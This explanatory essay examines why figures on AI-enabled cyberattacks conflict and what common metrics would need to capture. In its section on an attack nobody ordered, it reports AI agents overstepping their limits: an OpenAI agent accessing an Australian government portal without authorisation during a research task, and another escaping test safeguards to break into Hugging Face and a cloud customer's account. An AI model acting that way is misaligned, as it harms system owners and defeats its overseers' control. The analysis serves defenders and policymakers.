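# Standard metrics for AI-generated cyberattacks: why they are needed and what they would have to capture

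## What counts as an AI-generated cyberattack?

A cyberattack is an attempt to get into a computer system without permission, or to steal from it, damage it or shut it down. Attackers now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of this work. Governments, companies and insurers want to know what share of attacks involves AI, whether those attacks are more effective than others, and what difference the AI makes. As of December 2026, there is no agreed way to measure any of this. Published figures conflict, partly because the people who produce them count different things under similar names.

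### How an attack unfolds

Suppose a criminal wants the client records of a small accounting firm. The criminal first finds out who works there and which software the firm runs, which security specialists call reconnaissance. Next, the criminal looks for a way in, such as a flaw in the software (a search called vulnerability discovery) or an employee who will give a password to a convincing stranger (social engineering). Once inside, the criminal finds and copies the records, and may demand money for keeping them private. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC), a government agency, warns in *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* that the move from initial compromise to data theft, extortion or disruption can be rapid. Real attacks often skip stages, repeat them or fail partway.

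Investigators describe these steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue from the American non-profit MITRE. It gives standard names and numbers to attackers' goals, called tactics, and their methods, called techniques, so that investigators at different companies can be sure they mean the same thing. When the criminal gathers the accounting firm's records, the tactic is Collection. Copying them from the disk of an office computer is the technique Data from Local System, number T1005. The entry is the same whether a person or an AI model copied the files.

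An AI agent can take actions as well as answer questions. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* describes an everyday agent, made by connecting a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to tools such as web search and instructing it to summarise email or compile a daily news digest. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, stresses in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) that agents make decisions in response to changing conditions. An agent that can read a web page, write a program and run it has most of the capabilities an attacker needs.

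### What the AI does

The smallest role an AI can play in an attack is to give advice. The criminal asks a chatbot to explain an error message or summarize a stolen spreadsheet, and does everything else by hand.

AI can also produce what the attacker sends or runs, including code. GAO points to high-quality text for phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files) and to deepfakes (convincing fake recordings or images). In these cases a person still chooses the target and launches the attack, but the model writes the email or the program.

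In a less familiar arrangement, the malware (harmful software) itself consults an AI model while it runs and acts on the answer, so part of its behaviour is not fixed in advance. Security researchers at Talos found malware of this type, which a headline in the Australian trade publication iTnews described as letting commercial AI models "call the shots".

Finally, an AI agent can carry out stages of the attack itself. GAO lists this among emerging trends and describes agents that complete several stages with minimal human input. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, expect such agents to matter mainly because of their speed and reach. Their report *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes agents that probe many possible entry points and change tactics faster than defenders can coordinate. How much a person still decides varies widely between cases,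 and any scale of autonomy has to account for that.

Real cases can be hard to classify, as two examples from GAO show. In February 2026, a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services in a widespread attack on devices with weak passwords and no second login check. GAO's summary does not separate what those services advised, wrote or did. In June 2026, an attacker used AI to build a laboratory in which several agents collected attack techniques from published security research, tested them against security products and reported the results. GAO lists this case under cyberattacks, though its summary mentions no victim. The laboratory would therefore belong in a count of criminal uses of AI but not in a count of breaches.

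The common labels blur these roles. Euronews' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI-powered cyberattacks. Here’s why* (2026) applies "AI-powered" to cyberattacks in general, whereas GAO uses the same word for the malware laboratory and prefers "AI-leveraged" as its general term. In November 2025, Anthropic used "AI-orchestrated" for a spying campaign in which, by its account, its Claude model did most of the work. "AI-generated" best fits something a model has written, but people also use it for whole attacks. A count of attacks that include an AI-written email and a count of attacks that an AI agent ran from start to finish could therefore appear under the same headline, even if the numbers differ enormously.

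From here on, "AI-enabled attack" means any cyberattack that uses an AI model in one or more stages, which is close to the ACSC's use of the term. "AI-generated" refers only to emails, code or actions that a model produced. "Threat actor" means the person, group or state behind an attack.

### An attack that nobody ordered

That last definition assumes that somebody is behind the attack, which was not true of a breach on 19 June 2026, Australian time. An AI agent got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government website for figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was running the agent internally without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent's task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled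 in parliament, records that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

OpenAI's security team had noted the event by 12 August, after a review of billions of runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September, and staff there found the message a day later in an inbox for public tip-offs. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

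Some experts doubted that this was an attack at all. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the journalist Alexander Martin (2026) that it was unclear whether the event was a hack "in the normal sense of the term". Alexander Martin's article, *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, used archived copies of the site to argue that the portal may simply have let the agent in. The doubt was reasonable on 25 September, when neither OpenAI nor the government had explained what the agent did, but it is weaker now. In the email to Services Australia, which Information Age quotes, OpenAI described a model that got the server to carry out instructions without a private account or password. Three days after the article, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and wrote that its models had accessed Australian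 government websites in ways they were not authorised to.

The access was unauthorised, by OpenAI's own account, and an AI did all of it. Whether it belongs in a count of AI-enabled attacks depends on how "attack" is defined. The Medicare breach counts if an attack is any unauthorised access to a system, and it would sit near the top of any scale of autonomy. If an attack requires someone who intends to break in, the breach should be classed as a software failure instead.

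Australian authorities have tended to separate malicious use of AI from AI misalignment. The ACSC wrote its guidance on AI-enabled attacks for organisations facing malicious actors, and issued a separate alert, *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*, on AI systems that behave in ways their makers did not intend. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) used the term "AI-driven cyber incident" in the title of its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. It found that the government had well-tested procedures for malicious activity, but that they were not designed to identify or respond to an event like the one under review. Officials were unsure how new the incident was, so they were slow to consider its wider implications.

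The law has not settled what counts as an AI-generated cyberattack either. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach's direct effects minor. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly. The government's reviewers suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models.

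Another case came to light in July 2026. An OpenAI agent had escaped the safeguards around a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and into a customer's account at the cloud company Modal Labs. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a public monitor of AI incidents. Its machine-written entry, *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), attributes the access to "malfunction and misuse", which places it in both categories. PM&C expects more such incidents.

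Both ways of counting are defensible. An organisation that has to keep intruders out has good reason to count every intrusion, whatever its cause. Counting the Medicare case would mislead a police force that wants to know how many criminals use AI. A total doesn't work if readers have to guess which rule its compilers followed.

### Metrics, benchmarks and standards

A metric is a quantity and a rule for measuring it. One example is the monthly number of breaches reported to a regulator in which investigators found that the attacker had used AI. Anyone can invent a metric, and two companies can publish careful metrics whose results aren't comparable.

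A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare performance. A benchmark score describes how a model performs under test conditions, not how many attacks have occurred. However, a test can itself cause an attack. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while trying to solve ExploitGym, a benchmark of AI models' hacking ability.

A standard is an agreement to measure or name things in the same way. For example, if one country counted only road deaths at the scene of a crash and another counted all deaths within thirty days, the second would look more dangerous even if their roads were identical. The common thirty-day rule removes that difference. For AI-enabled attacks, MITRE ATT&CK provides something like a standard for names, but its list of techniques is not by itself a metric.

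### Prevalence, sophistication, uplift and capability

Even with agreed definitions, "how serious are AI-enabled attacks?" is at least four questions, and people often use evidence on one to answer another.

Prevalence is the share of a stated set of attacks that involved AI. If a country records 1,000 attacks in a year and investigators find AI in 300 of them, prevalence is 30%. The figure depends on which attacks are in the set, and it includes both attacks in which a criminal had a chatbot correct the spelling of an email and attacks in which an AI agent carried out the whole operation.

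Uplift is the difference AI makes to an attacker's results, compared with the same attacker without it. Comparing the success rates of attacks with and without AI can miss this difference, because the attackers who use AI may be less skilled. Suppose that 60 of 300 attacks with AI succeed, and 140 of 700 without it, so the success rate is 20% in both groups. If the attackers who used AI would have managed only 30 break-ins without it, AI doubled their results, and the uplift is 30 break-ins. Incident records don't include how many attacks would have succeeded without AI, so someone has to estimate that number or find it by experiment.

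An attack's sophistication is how much skill, novelty, planning or resources it shows, though sources weigh these differently. The February 2026 attack in GAO's report was widespread and involved several AI services, but it relied on stolen passwords and missing basic protections, so it was unsophisticated by most definitions. The uplift may still have been large if the attacker could not have worked on that scale without AI.

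Capability is what a model can do in a controlled test. A high score shows that an attack is possible for that model under those conditions, but not whether any criminal has access to the model, wants to use it that way, or would do better with it than with older tools. Widespread use doesn't show advanced capability either, because criminals may use AI in many attacks only to write fluent emails, which models have been able to do for years.

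Even careful writers can confuse these quantities. The National Academies expect AI to lower the cost and expertise that sophisticated operations require. This is a forecast about uplift for attacks that are sophisticated by some measure, and it is based largely on what models can now do. It could be right even if prevalence stayed low.

### What official reviews say is missing

In June 2026, the US National Academies found no widely accepted frameworks for evaluating how well AI systems perform offensive or defensive cyber tasks, or for tracking how those abilities change over time. They also noted that generative AI (AI that produces text, code or images) comes with no clear guarantees about its behaviour, so its results are probabilistic, which makes risk harder to judge. In November, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) similarly reported that there are no widely accepted criteria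 for assessing the offensive or defensive capabilities of generative AI, drawing on the literature, interviews and a multi-day meeting of experts.

Both statements are about capability, and GAO's appears in a passage on the difficulties of defenders who use AI tools. Citing either as a finding that nobody can count AI-enabled attacks would be a stretch. The broader gap does appear in the National Academies' terms of reference, which take the "current lack of reliable metrics for cybersecurity" as given and include the question of what could track changes in AI-related risk or in the balance between attackers and defenders. If security in general lacks reliable metrics, a measure of AI's part in it has little to build on.

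The National Academies compare the present with the late 1990s, when businesses rushed to connect to the internet. The new systems' capabilities were easy to demonstrate, but their security was hard to quantify. Systematic measurement of risk developed only gradually, after major incidents had led to reporting rules and a market for cyber insurance. The sixteen options GAO now offers policymakers include better sharing of threat information and more environments for testing AI, but not a common way of counting AI-enabled attacks.

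## Why do published figures on AI attacks disagree?

Companies and researchers count AI-enabled attacks differently because they have no agreed method. A working paper from April 2025 put the share of ransomware attacks driven by AI at 80%. In a survey that year by the security company Bitdefender, 63% of respondents reported an AI attack. Its competitor CrowdStrike announced in 2026 that attacks by AI-enabled adversaries had risen by 89%. These figures can't be used to check one another because the first is a share of attacks, the second is a share of survey respondents and the third is a growth rate.

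To interpret such a figure, a reader needs to know its unit of count (such as an email, a breach or a survey answer), its denominator (the total it is a share of), what the compilers accepted as use of AI, and who gains if the number is high. The ransomware paper is a good place to start because it includes enough of its data for readers to check the sums.

### The 80% ransomware figure

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) linked 2,272 of 2,811 recorded ransomware events, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled Threat Actors". Ransomware is malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and many gangs also steal the files and threaten to publish them. Two researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management wrote the paper with two employees of Safe Security, a company that sells software for scoring cyber risk.

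The paper lists eight "AI-enabled" groups, from LockBit with 815 attacks to FunkSec with 74, and their totals add up to exactly 2,272. Siegel and colleagues therefore counted every attack by a group with that label, whether or not AI had any part in the attack.

This is a particular problem with ransomware because large groups such as LockBit maintain the malware and rent it to "affiliates", who carry out the attacks. *Understanding Ransomware Threat Actors* (2023), an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, describes a large number of unconnected affiliates whose methods vary significantly. If one affiliate uses a chatbot, we can't infer that the others do. Other people have also been able to use LockBit's ransomware since September 2022, when the program for building it leaked.

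A second table in the paper gives yearly totals for the "top 10" AI-associated ransomware groups. Its 2024 column adds up to 2,811, the denominator that the paper presents as all recorded ransomware events. Eight of the ten are the groups that the paper calls AI-enabled. The other two, Play (340 attacks) and Medusa (199), account for all 539 attacks that supposedly had no link to AI. The 80.83% figure is therefore the eight groups' share of the ten groups' attacks. If all ten groups are AI-associated, the share should have been 100%. Neither table gives the total for all ransomware groups, so AI's share of ransomware in general can't be calculated from them.

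The evidence for the labels is also thin. Siegel and colleagues cite one source for each group. The sources for LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV and BlackBasta, which together account for three quarters of the 2,272 attacks, are US government advisories. Gooding (2025) points out in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* that none of these advisories mentions AI. The source for Akira is a web page whose title describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025". This is a prediction, so it can't support a count of attacks in 2024. The sources for Cactus and DragonForce are security companies' pages about a single infection and a single victim.

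The exception is FunkSec, whose operators appear to use AI to help them develop malware, according to Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025). Even if AI contributed to all 74 of FunkSec's attacks, they would make up 2.6% of the 2,811 attacks.

The paper's attack counts conflict with other sources. It lists 34 FunkSec attacks in 2023 and 74 in 2024, but Check Point Research dates the group's emergence to late 2024 and found that it published more than 85 victims that December alone. The paper lists 314 Akira attacks in 2024, while Comparitech's *Akira ransomware* (2025) lists 272. The paper also lists 117 RansomHub attacks in 2023, but FBI and CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2024) dates that group to February 2024. Its ransomware previously went by the names Cyclops and Knight, which may explain the discrepancy.

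Some disagreement is to be expected, because even the number of attacks, which should be the easy part of the calculation, is uncertain. Much of what outsiders know about ransomware groups comes from the groups' own claims. Gangs publish victims' names on "leak sites", but CISA warns that LockBit's site lists only victims who refused to pay the first ransom, sometimes months after the attack. France's cybersecurity agency could neither confirm nor rule out a breach in about 13% of the LockBit alerts it handled, because those alerts came from the attackers' online claims.

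Siegel and colleagues don't define AI use either, and their examples suggest that they included much ordinary automation. They describe WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks of self-spreading malware from 2017, as AI-powered attacks, and say the malware families Emotet and Ryuk have "AI-like features". Malware can spread by itself or choose which files to lock by following fixed rules written by a programmer. If that counts as AI, the figure has little to do with the language models that most readers of the paper probably had in mind.

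### How the figure spread, and its withdrawal

The claim became stronger as people repeated it, starting within the paper. The main text attributes 80.83% of attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", while the summary describes AI as driving 80% of attacks. MIT Sloan then promoted the paper in a post titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. TechRadar's headline, *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*, presented the remaining attacks as a finding. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, told readers that the statistic was based on "comprehensive, real-world data".

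Safe Security's *Emerging Threats in Cybersecurity* went furthest, claiming that AI was "responsible for automating over 80% of ransomware operations". This turned a statement about which groups use AI into one about how much of an attack AI carries out autonomously, on which the paper had no data.

Safe Security had an obvious interest in a high number. The page with the "automating" claim also advertises the company's risk-scoring platform. MIT's cybersecurity programme is a consortium in which companies pay to collaborate on working papers. Gooding notes that the paper's closing advice, to embrace AI in managing cyber risk, echoes Safe Security's marketing. These interests don't prove the figure wrong, and the arithmetic is bad regardless of who benefited. But readers who saw MIT's name probably assumed the paper had received more independent review than working papers get.

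The figure circulated for months before security researchers objected publicly. In late October 2025 Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the groups the paper named, called it "absolutely ridiculous". He denied the paper's claim that the gang REvil used AI to set its ransom demands, and noted that REvil was active before the generative AI boom. MIT had taken the paper offline by 31 October. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* observed that the journalist who covered the withdrawal for TechRadar had also written its original story, which the new article didn't mention.

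TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) includes Siegel's reply that the paper's main points were that the use of AI in ransomware attacks is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare now. The second point is hard to dispute, but the paper's own table doesn't support the first. The eight labelled groups carried out 2,262 attacks in 2023 and 2,272 in 2024, which is almost no change. Because the labels are the same for both years, the table also couldn't have shown a group starting to use AI in between.

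A revised version of the paper was supposed to follow, but none appears to have come out. In May 2026, the MIT Sloan article that had promoted the research, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, still carried a note that the paper "is being updated".

Some critics went further than their evidence allowed. Beaumont wrote that he had never seen an AI ransomware incident, and other investigators agreed. That is good evidence that AI is not running whole ransomware attacks on a large scale, but weaker evidence that attackers are not using it in a supporting role. Someone who examines a victim's computers may be unable to tell that the attacker asked a chatbot to fix a script. The criticism establishes that nobody knows the true share, which could be well above 2.6% and still far below 80%.

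### Verizon's 31%

A carefully produced figure can also mislead if readers take it to measure something else. The American telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly study of security breaches, with data from almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, police forces and insurers. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (Hylender, Langlois et al., 2026) examined more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from November 2024 to October 2025. In 31% of cases, the attacker's first known step was to exploit a vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier. Headlines then presented the 31% as the share of breaches related to AI.

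According to the report, "Exploitation of vulnerabilities is now the most common initial access vector for breaches", where an access vector is a way in. The count includes breaches whether the attacker found the flaw by hand, with an ordinary scanning program or with an AI model, so the figure could have been just as high if no attacker had used AI all year. The denominator is about 20,000 breaches, excluding those caused by mistakes or insider misuse.

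The two subjects may have been mixed up because the report's introduction moves from exploited vulnerabilities to attackers' growing reliance on AI in consecutive sentences. It also refers to AI-assisted vulnerability research "so far in 2026", which is after the period the breach data covers. The report's findings about AI come from a separate analysis of Anthropic's data, in which the units are threat actors and techniques.

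AI could still have contributed to the rise from 20% to 31%, but the same report documents a more ordinary reason, that defenders fell behind. In 2025 the median organisation had to fix 16 of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue of those attackers are known to exploit, up from 11 the year before. Organisations fully fixed 26% of them, down from 38%, and the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. The breach count can't separate the effect of slower repairs from any effect of AI.

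The same report's figures for stolen passwords show how much a counting rule can matter. Passwords were previously the most common way in, at 22% of breaches, and fell to 13%. Part of the drop came from a new category for pretexting, in which the attacker deceives someone in a live conversation. Without that change, the figure would have been 16%. When the abuse of passwords is counted at any point in a breach, rather than only at the start, the figure is 39% and passwords are still the most common method. Anyone counting AI use would face the same choice. An attacker might break in with a stolen password and only then use a model to sort through the files, so a count of first steps would miss the AI.

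Comparing years is also difficult because the report's contributors change. For this edition, Hylender and colleagues also collected more data in bulk from large, publicly known extortion and spying campaigns. Some of the change in any category may therefore be due to changes in the data sources. Unlike the ransomware paper, Verizon's report includes its definitions, describes changes of method and shows uncertainty in its charts, so a reader who checks it can discover that the headline was wrong.

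### Surveys and growth rates

In a survey, the respondent decides what counts as an AI attack. Bitdefender's 63% is a share of respondents, so a company that received one suspicious email counts the same as a company that lost control of its network. Respondents may also be wrong about whether AI was used. A fluent phishing email written by a person can look machine-written, and most recipients cannot check.

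Some surveys ask security leaders about their concerns rather than about attacks that occurred. In a CrowdStrike-sponsored survey of 1,100 security leaders, 38% of chief information security officers ranked AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern. The threat analyst Harlan Carvey, whom Gooding cites, objected that such surveys measure what respondents fear. Fear is worth measuring, but it comes partly from headlines about earlier figures. A security chief who had read that 80% of ransomware used AI would have had good reason to rank AI-enabled ransomware first.

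Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley analysed surveys of cybercrime losses in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011) and found that a handful of respondents often accounted for most of the estimated total. If one person in a survey of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000, that claim adds $50 to the average loss per person and $10 billion to the estimate for a population of 200 million. Nobody verifies the claim, and there are no negative losses to offset an exaggerated one.

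With a yes-or-no question like Bitdefender's, every respondent counts once, so a single huge answer can't skew the result. But the answers are still unverified, and when an event is rare, mistaken answers can badly distort the result. If 5% of companies had really suffered an AI-enabled attack, and one in ten of the others wrongly believed that they had, the survey would report 14.5%, and almost two thirds of the reported victims would be mistaken.

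CrowdStrike's 89% is a growth rate with no starting level, so attacks could have risen from 100 to 189 or from 10,000 to 18,900. Like the ransomware paper's figure, it counts attacks by groups labelled as using AI. Such a count can rise because those groups attack more often or because more groups get the label. If a gang that carries out 100 attacks every year starts translating its emails with a chatbot, the count may rise by 100 even though the total number of attacks hasn't changed. Readers need to know whether the list of groups stayed the same between the two years.

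Official bodies can also pass on figures of uncertain origin. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, wrote in its 2025 threat report that AI-supported phishing "reportedly" made up more than 80% of observed social engineering worldwide by early that year. People who quote the sentence tend to drop the word "reportedly", which shows that ENISA was relaying the number. Gooding uses the same report as evidence against the 80% ransomware figure, since it describes AI malware mainly as demonstrations by researchers. Both claims in the report can be true, because AI could write most phishing emails while playing little part in the ransomware that sometimes follows, but two figures of "80%" in the same year are easy to confuse.

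| Figure | Unit of count | Denominator | What makes it "AI" | Who gains from a high figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.83%, Siegel and colleagues | Ransomware attack | Attacks by ten groups in 2024 | A label on the group | Safe Security, which sells risk scoring |
| 31%, Hylender and colleagues | Breach | About 20,000 breaches, without errors and insider misuse | Nothing; the headlines added it | Verizon, which sells security services |
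| 63%, Bitdefender | Survey answer | All respondents | The respondent's own judgement | Bitdefender, which sells security software |
| 89%, CrowdStrike | Attack | None; a change from the year before | A label on the adversary | CrowdStrike, which sells security software |

All four figures come from companies that sell protection, or from work that such a company helped to write. This is partly because a vendor with thousands of clients sees attacks that no university or ministry sees. Ignoring vendors' figures would therefore mean ignoring most of the available evidence. Shared definitions would make that evidence more useful. If Verizon and CrowdStrike both published the share of confirmed breaches with evidence of AI use at any stage, readers could learn something about the companies' clients or methods of investigation from a gap between the results.

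### The decisions that rest on such figures

Some companies already feed attack counts into decisions automatically. Safe Security's software estimates how likely a particular group is to attack a particular kind of organisation within twelve months, and updates the estimate daily. The company says a rise in LockBit's activity can immediately raise the modelled risk for all affected organisations. An error in the count could therefore change the risk scores that executives see, even if nobody had seen the count reported in the news.

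Government policy has a similar problem. CSIS's *Who Pays?*, an analysis of AI-powered attacks from a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government clarify who is liable for harm involving AI. It concedes that the costs of cyberattacks are "difficult to estimate" and instead cites individual ransoms, such as the $4.4 million that the fuel company Colonial Pipeline paid in 2021 and the $15 million that the casino operator Caesars paid in 2023. These cases show that ransomware is expensive but not how much of the expense is due to AI, and the Colonial attack predates ChatGPT.

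Gooding argues that inflated statistics distort priorities and budgets. This is plausible, but documented cases of a specific budget or law resting on a wrong figure about AI are hard to find. The stronger argument for common metrics is that different decisions require different numbers, and the published figures rarely match the decision at hand. An insurer setting premiums needs to know whether AI makes claims more frequent or more costly. Prevalence alone isn't enough, since AI could be used in every attack without causing any additional claims. A government considering limits on a new model needs to know about uplift, which none of the four figures measures.

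The main reply is that rough figures are good enough, because the basic defences are the same whoever or whatever is attacking. Hylender and colleagues themselves write that "the fundamentals still matter most", meaning knowing what systems one has, fixing known flaws promptly and rehearsing the response to a breach. Beaumont likewise wants organisations to concentrate on stolen passwords and missing second login checks. MIT Sloan's article inadvertently supports this view. Its editors removed the references to the withdrawn paper, and Church's recommendations, such as automatic software repair and better reporting to executives, still make sense without the paper's figure.

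The reply is largely right for a small accounting firm, which should install updates and require a second login check whether AI is involved in 3% of attacks or 80%. It is less convincing for organisations that can't do everything at once, which includes most large ones. Hylender and colleagues found that even at their best, organisations fix only 30% to 40% of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue within a week of detecting them. That rate barely changed over several years, despite new tools and pressure from regulators. Organisations therefore have to choose what to fix first, and the best choice depends on what attackers can do.

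At present, the longer attackers have left a vulnerability alone, the less likely they are to return to it. In six years of data, the probability of renewed exploitation fell by roughly half after 30 days without activity and continued to fall over the following months. Hylender and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be smarter to fix recently attacked flaws first. One likely reason for the pattern is that attackers can build and maintain only so many tools at a time, and they warn that AI could remove this limit by automating the work. If it did, attackers would return to old flaws and organisations would have to change the order in which they fix them, though the basic advice to install updates would stay the same. A survey of security chiefs would be unlikely to detect such a change, but a count that used the same definitions every year might.

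## How can anyone tell that AI was used?

To count AI-enabled attacks, someone must decide whether AI played a part in each case, and the victim often can't get the best evidence. If the criminal who attacked the accounting firm asked a chatbot for help, that conversation took place on the criminal's computer and an AI company's servers, neither of which the firm can access.

Investigators and researchers rely on several partial sources of evidence, each covering a different set of attacks. They examine what attackers leave behind, search AI companies' logs, read criminals' conversations, set up decoy computers and run statistical tests on text.

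### Traces on the victim's systems

The clearest evidence of AI use is malware that queries a model while it runs. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay comparing the available sources of evidence, gives the example of LAMEHUG, which requests new code from a language model during an attack. These requests are written into the program, so an investigator who finds LAMEHUG has little doubt that AI was involved.

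Code that a model wrote beforehand is harder to identify. In August 2025, Microsoft detected a phishing campaign against US organisations and concluded that a language model had written its malicious file. According to Sublime Security's *Using AI signals within malicious email for attack detection and threat hunting*, Microsoft found five kinds of traces, including overly descriptive names and an over-engineered structure. Some human programmers also write like that. Microsoft used its own AI tool, Security Copilot, for the analysis, so the finding rests partly on a model's judgement of the code's style.

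An attacker's behaviour can also suggest that AI was used. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) describes Microsoft's analysis of a break-in at an internet provider. Within seven minutes of the first command that investigators recovered, the attacker was searching subscriber records. The attacker carried out several tasks at once, and after failed attempts the software adjusted its settings and tried again. Speed alone is weak evidence of AI, since ordinary scripts have been faster than people for decades. Correcting errors quickly across several tasks at once is better evidence, because few scripts or people can do it.

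Microsoft identified the software as CyberStrikeAI, an "agentic framework" designed for authorised security tests. It lets AI agents plan an attack and carry it out with ordinary hacking tools. Microsoft's timings don't include any preparation before the first recovered command, and a person may still have guided the operation. Behavioural evidence is therefore better for detecting AI use than for judging how autonomous the AI was.

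Investigators occasionally also see inside the attacker's own systems. The security company Gambit Security got access to an attacker's private servers and found the project folder and permission settings for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Check Point Research monitored the infrastructure of the developer of the VoidLink malware and used internal documents found there to reconstruct how and when the developer had used AI. Such cases are very informative, but they are too rare to be used to estimate how often attackers use AI.

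Most attacks are never investigated this closely. The essay on visibility cites a US Department of Justice finding that victims report only 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement, and adds that many investigations are too shallow to determine whether AI was involved. A company that pays for an investigation mainly wants to remove the intruder and restore its systems, and knowing whether the attacker used AI rarely changes how it does that.

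These losses multiply. Suppose that attackers used AI in 400 of 1,000 attacks. Victims report 150 of the attacks, and investigators examine 50 of those closely. If the 50 are typical, 20 of them involved AI, and if half of those left recognisable traces of it, investigators will record ten AI-enabled attacks. Ten is 1% of all attacks, 7% of reported attacks and 20% of closely examined attacks. Someone compiling statistics could honestly publish any of these percentages, but they are all at most half the true 40%. In practice, the 50 wouldn't be typical, because victims are more likely to pay for a thorough investigation after a large and expensive attack.

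### Provider logs, criminal forums and decoys

AI companies can see what attackers asked their models to do, so their logs are the most detailed source of evidence. Google compares its Gemini logs with malware from real incidents to see both what attackers asked for and what they used. Anthropic has used its logs to build a database of attackers' techniques.

A provider can count accounts most easily, but the number of accounts is not the number of attacks. One criminal may have ten accounts, and a professional security tester may make the same requests as a criminal. The provider also may not learn whether an attack succeeded or took place at all.

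Provider logs contain nothing about open-weight models that attackers run on their own computers. Attacks that involve several providers are also hard to count, because each provider sees only a fragment. The low-skilled attacker of February 2026, for example, used several commercial AI services. Such an attack goes uncounted if none of the providers recognises its fragment as part of an attack, but it counts three times if three of them do and someone adds up their totals. Outsiders can't check for either error, since providers decide what to publish.

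Criminal forums show what attackers want, what they can buy and what they think of it. Dupont and colleagues collected criminals' conversations about AI from January to July 2025. According to the essay's summary of their study, criminals actively debated which models to adopt but were generally sceptical that AI was useful for attacks. These conversations took place more than a year before the events of autumn 2026, and opinions have probably changed since.

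Researchers can count posts and products on criminal forums and record prices, but they can rarely connect a post to a particular attack. Skilled groups seldom discuss their methods there, and much of the discussion is uninformed. Some sellers also offer poor tools for a quick profit, so a rise in advertisements for criminal AI may show only that more sellers are cheating other criminals.

A honeypot is a decoy computer that looks like a real target. It has no legitimate users, so almost any visitor is suspicious, and its owner can record every command. The research organisation Palisade has run one designed to detect AI agents. The method avoids two of the problems above, because no victim has to report anything and it works whichever model the attacker uses. The owner can also calculate what share of all visitors to the honeypot behave like AI agents, because the same records cover both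 groups.

The resulting share still doesn't measure how common AI is in attacks generally. A honeypot mostly attracts attackers who search the internet for any weak machine, while a group targeting a particular bank has no reason to visit it. Simple automated scanners account for much of the traffic, so AI agents could make up a tiny share of visits even if they were common among the attackers who do serious damage.

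### AI-written email

One of the few large measurements of AI use in real attacks comes from researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago, who worked with the security company Barracuda to analyze hundreds of thousands of malicious and unsolicited emails from February 2022 to April 2025. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that by April 2025 AI was generating 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise emails. In business email compromise, a fraudster typically asks a senior employee, such as the chief financial officer, to transfer money.

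Text detectors generally look for statistical regularities. The security company LevelBlue explains that some measure how predictable each word is from the words before it, and how much the sentences vary in length and structure. AI text tends to be more predictable and uniform than human writing. Detectors also give false positives, flagging text that a person wrote.

Nobody knows for certain whether a person or AI wrote any of these emails, so the detectors' results can't be checked directly. The researchers therefore tested the detectors on emails sent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. People almost certainly wrote those emails, so any that a detector flags are false positives. The researchers also generated emails with AI to see how many the detectors would catch. All three detectors they ran showed a steady rise after ChatGPT's release. The 51% and 14% come from the most precise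 detector, and the researchers present them as minimums, a qualification missing from Barracuda's headline.

Even a low false positive rate can inflate the measured share of AI-written emails. Suppose a detector flags 140 of 1,000 business email compromise messages as AI-written. If it catches every AI-written email but also wrongly flags 5% of those written by people, about 95 of the flagged emails are AI-written and the other 45 are false positives. The true share of AI-written emails is then about 9.5% instead of 14%, and people wrote about a third of the flagged emails.

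In general, if *q* is the share of emails that the detector flags, *f* the share of human emails that it wrongly flags and *s* the share of AI emails that it catches, the true share *p* is

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

The error rates in this table are invented for illustration, and are not those of the study.

| Detector's errors | Spam, 51% flagged | Business email compromise, 14% flagged |
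|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 14% |
| Wrongly flags 5% of human emails | 48% | 9% |
| Wrongly flags 10% of human emails | 46% | 4% |
| Misses 20% of AI emails | 64% | 18% |
| Wrongly flags 5% and misses 20% | 61% | 12% |

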